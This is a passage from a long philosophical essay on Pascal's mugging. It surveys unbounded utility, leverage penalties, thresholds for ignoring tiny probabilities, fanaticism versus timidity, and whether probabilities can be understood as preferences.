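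The trouble is worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery offers utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Multiplying each utility by its chance gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53 and so on. If you add these in pairs from the beginning, every pair has a negative sum and the lottery looks worse than nothing, but if you set the 0.5 aside and pair up the rest, every sum is positive and the lottery looks better than nothing. Christiano shows that the conflict follows from a weaker principle than full dominance, namely that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome.

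He thought the easiest solution by far was to give up unbounded utility, but added that it is a statement about our preferences, "so it's not clear we get to 'reject' it." For someone who can't give it up, he suggested no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to violating dominance. Another commenter wrote that he and Alex Mennen had been making much the same point for some time, and that unbounded utility was the thing to abandon.

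Others thought the proof assumed too much about probabilities. One commenter argued that unbounded utilities cause no trouble as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. In that case, someone could form any finite mixture of the lotteries she considers possible and never face L. Another said that this left room for "some sort of 'leverage penalty'" that makes such gambles improbable from the start.

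In a casino, we have ordinary evidence for excluding huge payoffs, because the house can't pay more than it has. If it has 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about a trillion, a St Petersburg gamble that pays up to that amount is worth only $41 on average. A gambler therefore has a reason to refuse to pay more than that, however much she likes money. The question is whether we have a similar reason to exclude gambles over whole universes.

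Christiano thought not. His own uncertainty about how many happy people exist already seemed to have the form of a St Petersburg gamble. Some universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seemed to him only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours, and he would have been very surprised if nobody could reasonably think so. A leverage penalty makes it improbable that *your* decision is the one that affects 3↑↑↑3 people, but it doesn't make it improbable that so many people exist. If such a universe is possible, 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations might all make similar decisions about what to have for lunch, and the stakes of those decisions would be just as large.

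He added that showing the gambles to be impossible wouldn't fully justify the preferences. If you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then learn that B can never happen, you no longer face a contradiction in practice, but you have still learned that your intuitions didn't reflect consistent preferences. Likewise, a penalty that keeps L from ever arising leaves Ruth with preferences that would contradict each other if L arose.

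### How sure are you that you don't care?

In the thread under *Pascal's Muggle*, the commenter who argued from duplicates wrote his argument as a dialogue in which he tells the mugger that he isn't sure he cares about the simulated people as much as the mugger thinks. Another commenter had the mugger ask whether he then thinks the probability that he *should* care that much is only about one in 3↑↑↑3.

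The reply works because a utility function can misdescribe an agent's preferences. Suppose Ruth is 99 per cent sure that her values have a bound with N at 10 billion, and 1 per cent sure that every life adds as much as the one before. To combine the two views, she counts the first life saved as one unit on both. The stranger's offer is then worth at most about 14 billion units on the bounded view and a googolplex on the unbounded one. Multiplying a googolplex by 1 per cent, and then by a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that he is honest, makes no practical difference. She should therefore pay him, although she is almost certain that his offer has a limited value.

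To prevent this by adjusting the 1 per cent, Ruth would have to lower her credence that her values are unbounded to about one in a googolplex. That would be another leverage penalty, this time on a hypothesis about Ruth rather than the universe. Hanson's count doesn't help, because it doesn't measure how much a person values large numbers of lives.

She could instead question the common scale, since there is no obvious reason why the first life must be worth the same on both views. She could also give each view votes in proportion to her credence in it, but then the bounded view would always win. Voting also doesn't account for how much is at stake on each view. If she were 51 per cent sure that animals don't matter, she would have to ignore them completely.

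Under reductive utility, the view that Demski criticises, someone who knew all the facts about the universe could not be uncertain about value. On this view, any facts about what Ruth should care about must be somewhere in the universe, perhaps in her brain or in what she would conclude after long reflection. Under Demski's alternative, she can treat "I would decide on reflection that simulated people matter equally" as another event with a probability and a utility. Neither approach makes that event improbable enough to stop the mugger.

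An orthodox decision theorist would answer that if utilities only represent preferences between gambles, Ruth's preferences already include the choices she makes when she is unsure what she values. Suppose she would refuse the stranger's offer, and any larger one, after thinking about that uncertainty as carefully as she can. Then the utility function that represents her is bounded, and there is no further function she might be wrong about. This answer is consistent, but it isn't available to anyone who thinks careful reflection could reveal that she had valued too little.

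At least one person in the thread thought it could. After thinking a bit more, he decided that he did care about simulated people almost exactly as much as the mugger had supposed. If he had begun with a credence of one in 3↑↑↑3 that he should care that much, a little reflection could not have changed his mind.

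## The view that small probabilities should be believed but ignored

Ruth could also leave both her credence and her utility function alone. She might give the stranger's story a credence of one in 10²⁰, value a googolplex of lives a googolplex times as much as one, and still keep her five dollars because she follows a threshold rule, which tells her to ignore such small chances when deciding what to do. Someone who adopts this rule has to show that it is a reasonable way to choose, but not that it matches some state of the world, since it makes no claim about the world.

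### A rule with a long history

The idea is almost as old as the St Petersburg paradox. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the paradox. He wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the view, named it "Nicolausian discounting" after him. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. That is roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, and Buffon observed that such a man doesn't worry about it.

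In its simplest form, the rule drops unlikely outcomes from the calculation of expected utility. For a threshold ε,

value of an act = the sum of p(o) × u(o) over every outcome o with p(o) ≥ ε,

where p(o) is the outcome's probability and u(o) its utility. Suppose ε is one in a million. If Ruth pays, there is a chance of one in 10²⁰ that the stranger saves a googolplex of lives, and otherwise he just keeps her money. Only the second outcome counts, so she does better to give the five dollars to charity. The stranger gains nothing by promising more, because the utility of an outcome makes no difference once the rule has dropped it. The sum can't diverge either, since only finitely many outcomes can reach the threshold. The St Petersburg gamble, in which every possible prize adds one unit, is worth 13 units with Buffon's threshold and 19 with this one.

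The philosopher Nicholas Smith calls such probabilities "rationally negligible" and defends ignoring them. Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero. But nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so Smith argues that any norm for practical reasoning has to allow a margin of error, and that we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson objects in *In defence of fanaticism* that this new norm would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore outcomes with probabilities below ε, we may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually outcomes of any probability.

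Wilkinson also points out that the threshold varies in the version Smith seems to prefer. When an act has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith puts the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. This deals with the St Petersburg gamble, which was Smith's main concern, but it doesn't help Ruth. If she sees only a few ways the stranger's offer could turn out, she has to count them all.

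Monton argues that we only live once, so the common long-run defence of maximising expected utility fails when probabilities are tiny. The average result of many independent gambles is very likely to be close to their expected value, but nobody lives long enough to benefit from this when each gamble has one chance in 10²⁰ of success. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) illustrates the problem with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads means a thousand googolplex happy planets. There will be 20 million tosses before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and the chance that even one lands heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

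Wilkinson thinks Monton's argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but less when they make moral choices. Many people make moral choices, so even if each of them will probably lose their gamble, the world as a whole may still gain. This reply works best when the gambles are independent. If the stranger needs magic to keep his promise, and magic doesn't exist, then everyone who pays someone like him loses.

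Supporters of the rule also have to choose a threshold. *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's undated preprint about the design of AI agents, sets it at or above the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed, which might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that a breakdown could explain any evidence for a less likely hypothesis, so no evidence could make that hypothesis more probable than a breakdown. This isn't always true. If Yudkowsky's coin-flip example used 40 flips instead of 20, the exact sequence would have a prior well below 10⁻¹⁰, but a breakdown would be very unlikely to make someone see that particular sequence. The argument is more plausible for the mugger's story, since people who lose touch with reality sometimes think that the fate of the world depends on them.

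### Splitting a risk and repeating it

A serious problem with the simple rule is that its result depends on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose a dam has one chance in 100,000 of bursting this year, and Ruth ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. She takes the risk of a burst into account. But an engineer could divide the dam into 100 sections that are equally likely to give way first. Each section then has one chance in ten million of giving way first, so Ruth ignores all 100 outcomes, and with them the whole risk of a burst, even though the dam is no safer.

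Sometimes the rule ignores every outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a gift of up to one year of happy life, with the exact length determined by chance. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule can't be used to value the gift, though anyone would want it.

Suppose a dam has one chance in 100,000 of bursting. However we divide the burst into 100 separate ways it could happen, their probabilities must add up to one in 100,000. An agent would contradict herself if she gave each way a credence of zero but the burst a credence of one in 100,000. She could, however, use a threshold that ignores each way but not the burst as a whole. So a threshold can't be a disguised belief, though a critic might suspect that the leverage penalty is one.

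In *Deontological decision theory* (2022), Barrington describes other problems with excluding unlikely possibilities. An agent who excludes them is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and an equally small risk of something much worse. Ruth wouldn't cross the room to remove a one-in-two-million chance of killing a thousand people, or even a billion people. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), a reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs argues that such neglect is irrational.

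Small risks also add up. Suppose an insurer charges one cent for a policy that pays $1 million if an accident happens, and the chance of the accident is one in ten million. An insurer who follows the rule would count each policy as pure profit. But if she sells ten million of them, she collects $100,000 and should expect to pay out $1 million. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A man who ignored a one in 10,000 risk of dying each day would never see a reason to write a will, even though the risk is about 3.6 per cent over a year and 31 per cent over ten years.

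### Tails and whole plans

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, called tail discounting. An agent who uses it ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the bottom and top tails. An outcome is in the bottom tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold, and in the top tail if the chance of doing that well or better is below it. She compares acts by the expected value of the remaining outcomes and uses the tails only to break ties.

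This solves the problem of the dam. If some bursts are slightly worse than others, the worst nine of the 100 fall in the bottom tail, because their combined probability is below one in a million. Ruth still counts the other 91. She also has a reason to remove a small risk when she gives up nothing by doing so, because she uses the tails to break ties. She still refuses the stranger, because the promised outcome lies in the top tail.

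Pruss (2022) has a similar procedure for trimming unlikely extremes, and suggests applying it to policies instead of single decisions. His example is someone who lives forever and keeps turning down the same small chance of a gigantic benefit, so she almost surely misses out on infinite value. If she instead evaluates a policy of always accepting, her chance of receiving the benefit at least once is large, and she doesn't ignore it. The insurer should likewise evaluate her plan to sell ten million insurance policies as a whole, since no sensible threshold excludes a 63 per cent chance of at least one claim. The stranger gains little from this change. If each offer has a one in 10²⁰ chance of being honest, Ruth would need about 10¹⁴ independent offers before the chance that at least one was honest reached one in a million.

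Planning ahead also helps with a trap for people who ignore small probabilities. Suppose Ruth can either save one life for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The long shot is above her threshold and saves 2,000 lives on average, so she takes it. Now suppose she will face this choice only if two coins both land heads. Before the tosses, the long shot has a one-in-two-million chance of succeeding, which she ignores, while the safe option has a one-in-four chance. If she starts with a ticket for the long shot, valid only if both coins land heads, someone can charge her a dollar to swap it for the safe option. If both coins do land heads, the same person can charge her another dollar to swap back. Whether or not they land heads, she loses money and gains nothing.

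Kosonen considers this kind of trap, known as a money pump, a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. Ruth can escape it by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it, but she must then turn down the long shot when, judged by itself, it looks much better to her.

It is also hard to say which choices belong to the same plan. If ten million people each sell one of the insurance policies, a claim is just as likely as before, but each seller can ignore it. Likewise, ten million voters who each have a one in ten million chance of deciding an election can all ignore that chance. They might instead count the difference they make together, but Kosonen finds problems with this reply. The question matters to people who want to prevent human extinction, since one person's chance of doing so may be below the threshold even when a large group's chance is not. In the interview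 *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that people who discount small probabilities should still accept longtermism, the view that the far future matters most.

These repairs may not be enough. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that supporters of the view need a procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore, and that any precise procedure will either fail to exclude long shots or produce cyclic preferences. He applies this argument to tail discounting and to thresholds that vary with context.

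### Choosing by the middle outcome

If we raise the threshold in tail discounting towards one half, almost nothing remains except the outcome in the middle. An agent who uses only that outcome chooses the act with the best median, the result that the act is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. She doesn't have to defend a particular threshold, and she refuses the stranger because the middle outcome is that he is lying. But she will also make this choice:

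| | 51 per cent chance | 49 per cent chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | a gain of 1 | a catastrophe | 1 |
| Second act | 0 | a vast gain | 0 |

She prefers the first act no matter how bad the catastrophe or how large the gain. She therefore ignores a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas supporters of a threshold can at least say that they ignore only remote possibilities.

Applying the rule to whole plans helps when the stakes are modest and the choices are many. Suppose a bet has a 49 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 51 per cent chance of losing $1. The median result of one bet is a loss of $1, but the median result of a thousand independent bets is a gain of about $4,390, close to the expected value. This defence raises the question of why an agent shouldn't just maximise expected value. It also doesn't help with a one-off catastrophe that would leave nobody to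 make the remaining bets.

### Ten thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas's main argument applies to every method of comparing gambles. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and your chance of getting it only 0.1 per cent lower, so it seems worth making. After 10,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^10,000 years of life that works with a probability of about 0.00005. In the story you make 50,000 trades, which leaves you less than one chance in 10²¹, and you die that night.

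The general version uses any prize and any small reduction in probability. If some larger prize can always make up for a small reduction, a finite number of trades can bring the probability down from certainty to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last ticket must be better than the first. So we have to accept one of three things:

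- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit and any chance of success, however tiny, there is a finite prize that makes the gamble better than the sure benefit.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for some tiny reduction in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

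If you accept the third and prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge you to return to the first ticket and start again. Maximising expected value is reckless when value is unbounded, and a bounded utility function makes it timid. Ruth's threshold of one in a million also makes her timid, but only after she has accepted 13,808 trades and given up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of about one in a million. She refuses the next trade because it would take her below the threshold, though it is no worse than the ones she accepted. With Buffon's threshold, she would stop after 9,205 trades, with a chance of about one in 10,000.

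Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially strange. It implies that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one, however close the two probabilities are. Tail discounting also permits long shots that look as bad as the ones it rules out. If the threshold is 0.00001, Ruth would still give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize.

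Timid rules can also make a choice depend on distant events that it doesn't affect. Suppose there is a chance *p*, just below Ruth's threshold, that a remote galaxy contains *n* happy people. Ruth has two options. The first creates *n* people with a much smaller probability *q*, only if the galaxy is empty, which raises the total chance of *n* people above the threshold. The second creates a trillion times as many people with probability *p*, only if the galaxy contains the *n* people. If she applies tail discounting to the total number of people, she should choose the first option, even though the second would create far more people and is far more likely to succeed. If the galaxy were certainly empty, she would prefer the second.

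A threshold has one advantage over a bounded utility function. Suppose one coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. A second toss gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the limit of how good a life can be, you should prefer the first toss to avoid one second of misery. Tail discounting avoids this result because neither heads nor tails is unlikely.

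Recklessness also has problems. If an infinite prize is at least as good as every finite one, someone who is reckless about finite prizes will prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite benefit. She can also construct a version of the St Petersburg gamble that she considers better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas present these problems without choosing between recklessness and timidity.

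### Following expected value to the end

Wilkinson does choose, defending fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. He tries to do so without assuming that we should maximise expected value. In his main example, you can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your money would make the research succeed and allow infinitely many people to live blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the principle for harms, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. On this version, someone can exploit a fanatic with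 threats as easily as with promises.

Many people think fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust our instinct to ignore a 1 per cent risk. They are weaker evidence against refusing a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, since someone can reason badly about 1 per cent risks and still be right about far smaller probabilities.

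A better argument starts with someone who prefers saving a thousand people for certain to a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving any number of people, however large. Wilkinson asks what happens as the certain benefit gets smaller. If she eventually prefers the long shot, her preferences depend on the scale of the benefits, because multiplying the value of both options by the same number can reverse her choice, as happens with a bounded utility function. If she never prefers the long shot, she has the same problem as threshold rules, because there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one.

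Wilkinson's final argument uses stochastic dominance, a principle that even most opponents of fanaticism accept. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Between saving one life for certain and a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving an enormous number, neither option dominates the other. But suppose Ruth cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and is extremely uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Her probability distribution has to make extreme values unusually likely, as a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least 10²⁰ lives does. Because the total is so uncertain, saving one life hardly changes the chance that it reaches any given level. If the long shot's prize is large enough, it raises that chance by more at every level, and so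 dominates saving the one life.

Ruth should therefore choose the long shot. But if she learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, she would refuse it, whatever the facts turned out to be. She knows that years of archaeology would change her mind, yet she can't refuse now. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. She couldn't really be so uncertain about a Bronze Age civilisation, but she might be about the amount of life in the rest of the universe.

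A fanatic can also get into the same position. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two independent St Petersburg gambles. Every possible result of the second is finite, so someone with unbounded utilities would exchange any of them for the first gamble. If every prize in the second is then increased by one unit, she should choose the second by stochastic dominance, but she knows that when she learns its result, she will wish she had chosen the first. Kosonen presents a general result of this kind, in which stochastic dominance and a principle against such predictable reversals together imply that fanaticism is false. The Indus Valley argument is a problem for threshold rules, but it therefore doesn't give fanaticism an advantage over them.

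Always following expected value may be impossible anyway. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that, like a Cauchy distribution, has no expected value. If so, someone who relied on expected value alone could never say that one real option was better than another.

According to a forum summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with extremely plausible principles, but he doesn't conclude that we should be fanatics. He thinks sceptics of fanaticism should instead prefer "permissivism", which allows preferences to be incomplete. On this view, Ruth needn't rank the small chance of saving a googolplex of lives above or below the ordinary good that five dollars can do. She could keep her money without claiming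 that it would be irrational to pay.

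## The view that probabilities are partly preferences

Ruth can lower her credence in the stranger's story or limit the value she puts on the lives. These options are distinct only if credences and values are different kinds of thing, and some people in the debate doubt that they are. They suggest that a prior may itself be a preference, in which case neither the complexity penalty nor the leverage penalty has to match anything in the world.

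### What the weights could mean

Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, started from the idea that a reasoner gives a weight to each possible world, meaning each complete history that a universe could have. He listed four things these weights could mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
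- Some possible worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each one.

He complained mainly that all four were arbitrary. If only one world is real, nothing explains why it is this one, and since most possible worlds contain no life, we were extraordinarily lucky. Someone who has observed nothing also knows nothing about how that world became the real one, so she has no basis for choosing her weights. She has the same difficulty if some worlds are more real than others, as in Yudkowsky's picture of reality-fluid. If all worlds are equally real, she has no reason to think she is in one rather than another, but she can't give them all the same weight.

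Equal weights fail because infinitely many of them can't add up to 1, which is also why some complexity penalty is unavoidable. A commenter suggested using calculus, which can spread probability evenly over a continuous range. But the result then depends on how you label the points. The chance of a number below 0.5 is one in two if you spread probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, but one in four if you spread it evenly over their squares.

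The weights in Solomonoff's prior add up properly, but they depend on the choice of universal machine. Wei Dai asked where a totally ignorant reasoner could have got the information to choose one. Evolution might have given us a good prior through our genes, but he thought we could trust it only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian learning, and we would then have to ask what prior evolution started with.

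He leaned towards the view that the weights measure how much a person cares, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also saw that this view might only shift the difficulty to values, adding another hard problem to those we already have about them.

### Caring about worlds you are not in

Wei Dai thought that caring weights fit well with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole plan in advance. Suppose a man who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks Ruth for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him after tails. The coin lands tails. If Ruth updates on this, she gives heads a credence of zero, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses. If she is updateless, she keeps her original weights of one half each for heads and tails. The plan of paying is then worth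 half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so she pays.

She can see that the coin landed tails, but she still gives half her weight to a world where it landed heads, so this weight can't be her confidence that she is in that world. It is more natural to say that she still cares how things go there.

In most situations, an agent that updates its weights and one that doesn't will do the same thing. Suppose worlds A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ruth sees something that she would see in A and B but not in C. Updating changes the weights to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The ratio of A's weight to B's is still 5 to 3, so if her choice makes no difference in C, she should choose the same act whether or not she updates. This is why Wei Dai could describe ordinary updating as an approximation of updateless decision theory.

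One commenter asked what it would mean for an altruist to be almost certain of tails if she still cared about the heads worlds. The commenter guessed that a probability combines how much you care about a world with how much you think you can influence it. This is incompatible with the claim that probabilities only express how much you care, because it still includes ordinary credence.

### Do we care about simple worlds?

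If weights measure caring, the complexity penalty means each extra bit in a world's program halves how much Ruth cares about that world. A 20-bit world then matters 1,024 times as much to her as a 30-bit world. The leverage penalty means she cares less about a world in proportion to the number of people whose fate she decides there. Yudkowsky's question about what territory the penalties correspond to then doesn't arise, just as it didn't for a bound on utility.

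Many readers objected that this makes belief a matter of taste. One asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as he wants, which he called the "wishful thinking" prior. There are infinitely many such worlds, and also infinitely many where people get what they want by covering themselves in red body paint. He saw no reason to care especially about simple worlds. He used to think he should because the real world is simple, but that reason doesn't work if all worlds are real.

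Wei Dai replied that people care about other worlds, which is why they don't adopt the wishful prior. He asked whether the critic, given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets or go on much as before. If he would go on as before, Dai suggested, perhaps he already cares more about simple worlds. The critic thought this was a good point but said it left open what he would actually experience. When he was younger, he had tried wishing for things and had experienced failure.

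The lottery test shows that the critic acts as if simple worlds have more weight, but he would also act that way if he merely believed that he lived in one. A more direct test is to ask whether someone's pain matters half as much because the laws of physics in her universe take one more bit to write down. Few people would say it does. That answer counts against the view under the rule from the 2013 discussion, which allows Ruth to change her values only because of considerations about what she values.

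Another commenter objected that, by this reasoning, someone who cares about living until tomorrow should give no weight to worlds where he dies today, and would happily step in front of a bus. The commenter confuses caring about a world with liking it. A caring weight multiplies the importance of everything in a world, good and bad. A person who wants to live gives a low utility to being hit by a bus, and he looks both ways because worlds where he might be hit have a high weight for him.

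### Three people and a ticket

Suppose a stranger offers to save a million lives. Anna, Ben and Clara each start with a credence of one in a thousand that the offer is genuine, and each applies a penalty factor of one in a million. Anna applies it to her credence. Ben applies it to the value of the lives. Clara changes neither and applies it to the weight she gives everything that happens in the world where the offer is genuine. Each of them values the offer at a thousandth of a life, so nobody could tell from their answers where each had applied the penalty.

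A bookmaker now sells a ticket for ten cents that pays $1,000 if the offer is genuine.

| | Credence | Value of each life saved | Caring weight | Value of the offer | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 | 0.001 lives | $0.000001 |
| Ben | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.001 lives | $1 |
| Clara | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 lives | $0.000001 |

Ben buys the ticket because he gives less weight only to the lives and still values money as much as before. Anna and Clara refuse it. Side bets can therefore show whether someone has lowered a credence or only the value of one kind of outcome.

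No side bet can distinguish Anna's approach from Clara's. To value an act, Clara multiplies her credence in each world by her caring weight for it and by the utility of what the act would bring about there, then adds up the results. We can multiply each world's credence and caring weight together first and rescale these products so that they add up to 1. Someone who had the rescaled numbers as her credences and cared about all worlds equally would make the same choices as Clara.

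### When money is worth more in one case than another

The same problem is well known in the theory of how to measure beliefs. Economists call a utility "state-dependent" if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which someone receives it, as the value of every prize does for Clara.

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) raises a case like this one. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Suppose $100 would be worth three times as much to him if she lives, because they could enjoy it together. He can have $100 if she survives or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If $100 without her counts as one unit, the bet on her survival is worth ½ × 3, or 1.5 units, and the bet on the coin is worth ½ × 2, or 1 unit, so he chooses the bet on her survival. An observer who assumed that money was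 worth the same to him either way would conclude that he was 75 per cent sure she would live.

Savage proposed describing outcomes so that their value doesn't depend on which state occurs. To separate the husband's credence from his values, we could ask how much he would want "$100 and my wife alive and well" in the state where she dies in surgery. But that outcome is impossible in that state, and it is not clear that his answer would tell us much.

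Someone's bets may not reveal their probabilities even if they seem to value a prize equally in every state. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if a bill passes and 300 yen if it fails, and Tom is indifferent between getting a dollar if it passes and getting a dollar if it fails. An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Tom in both cases will conclude that he gives the bill an even chance. But Tom is also indifferent between 100 yen if it passes and 300 yen if it fails. An economist who assumes that a *yen* is worth the same to him in both cases will conclude that he thinks the bill is three times as likely to pass as to fail, a credence of 0.75. If Tom values each bet in proportion to its prize, both descriptions fit every bet he makes in either currency. To choose between them, we need to know which currency has a constant value for him, and we can't learn that from his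 bets.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, raises a broader doubt about Savage's outcomes, whose values are supposed to be independent of any probabilities. One of Savage's examples was a refreshing swim with friends. But swimmers sometimes get cramp and may drown as a result, so how much you want the swim depends on how likely you think those things are. Broome allows that treating complete possible worlds as outcomes might avoid this problem, but nobody makes practical decisions by comparing complete worlds.

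### The same preferences with different numbers

The Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which Demski used as an alternative to reductive utility, doesn't require basic outcomes. Its averaging rule for "A or B" uses only the probabilities that propositions already have, so an agent doesn't have to rank impossible gambles, such as one where a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. However, her preferences determine her probabilities less precisely in this framework.

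Bolker proved exactly how much freedom remains. Let P(A) and U(A) be the probability and utility of any proposition A. The following numbers represent the same preferences:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

The constants a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. The order of preference stays the same only if ad − bc > 0. The new probabilities add up to 1 only if cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition true in every world. The probabilities all stay positive only if cU(A) + d > 0 for every A that the agent considers possible.

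For example, suppose an agent gives equal credence to a good world and a bad one, and we choose a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1:

| | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U | 1 | −1 |
| cU + d | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| P′ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| U′ | 2/3 | −2 |

The conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1 and U(T), the average of the two utilities, is 0. Someone with the new numbers is more optimistic about which world she is in but thinks the bad world is worse. In each world, probability times utility is the same as before.

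The redescription can be strange when choices are involved. Suppose Ruth thinks that rain is as likely as not, whatever she does, and that she is equally likely to take her umbrella or leave it. Her utilities are 1 for having it in the rain, 0 for carrying it on a dry day, −2 for getting wet, and 1 for leaving it at home on a dry day. Taking it is worth 0.5 on average and leaving it −0.5. If we set c to 0.4 and keep the other constants, taking it is worth about 0.42 and leaving it about −0.63, so she still takes it. But the probability of rain is now 58 per cent if she takes the umbrella and 12.5 per cent if she leaves it. The new numbers still represent her preferences, but someone with these probabilities would treat taking the umbrella as a sign of rain. If we know that Ruth doesn't think this, we have a reason to reject the new numbers that doesn't come from her preferences.

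A transformation can turn Anna's numbers into Ben's. Anna gives a credence of 10⁻⁹ to the stranger saving a million lives. Suppose we measure utility in lives and set her overall expectation, U(T), to 0. If a, c and d are all 1 and b is 0, her new credence is about 0.001 and the new utility of a million saved lives is just under 1. She still refuses the bookmaker's ticket, because the transformation preserves all her preferences. An extra $1,000 on top of a million lives adds almost nothing to a utility already near its limit, whereas for Ben the money keeps its usual value.

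This redescription is available only if no possible outcome is as bad for Anna as losing one life, since otherwise cU + d would be zero or negative for some possibility. Suppose she thinks the death of all eight billion people is possible. Then c must be less than one in eight billion, and her credence in the rescue can rise by at most about one part in 8,000. The worse the outcomes she thinks possible, the less freedom there is to move a penalty out of her credence in this way.

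If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be, the probabilities can't change at all. Any c above 0 would make some very bad proposition's probability negative, and any c below 0 would do the same for some very good one, so c has to be 0 and d has to be 1. Ruth values lives without limit, whether saved or lost, so if her preferences fit the framework at all, they fix her credences completely. Omar's bounded utilities leave some freedom in his credences, but he never needed a leverage penalty.

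Broome points out that a utility function that is unbounded in only one direction can always be transformed into a bounded one. Unbounded utility of that kind therefore doesn't have to mean that anything is extremely desirable. But neither this nor any other transformation changes a person's preferences, so none affects whether she pays the mugger.

### What a set of preferences rules out

Someone who treats probabilities as preferences can't pick whatever probabilities he likes, though Wei Dai's critics sometimes wrote as if he could. Once his preferences are fixed, most probabilities are ruled out. Suppose only one of A, B and C can be true, and he prefers A to B, B to C, and "B or C" to "A or C". He can't regard all three as equally probable. If he did, the value of "A or C" would be halfway between those of A and C, and the value of "B or C" halfway between those of B and C, so he would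 have to prefer "A or C". His preferences make sense if, for example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 2 and 0. "A or C" is then worth 0.75 and "B or C" about 1.33.

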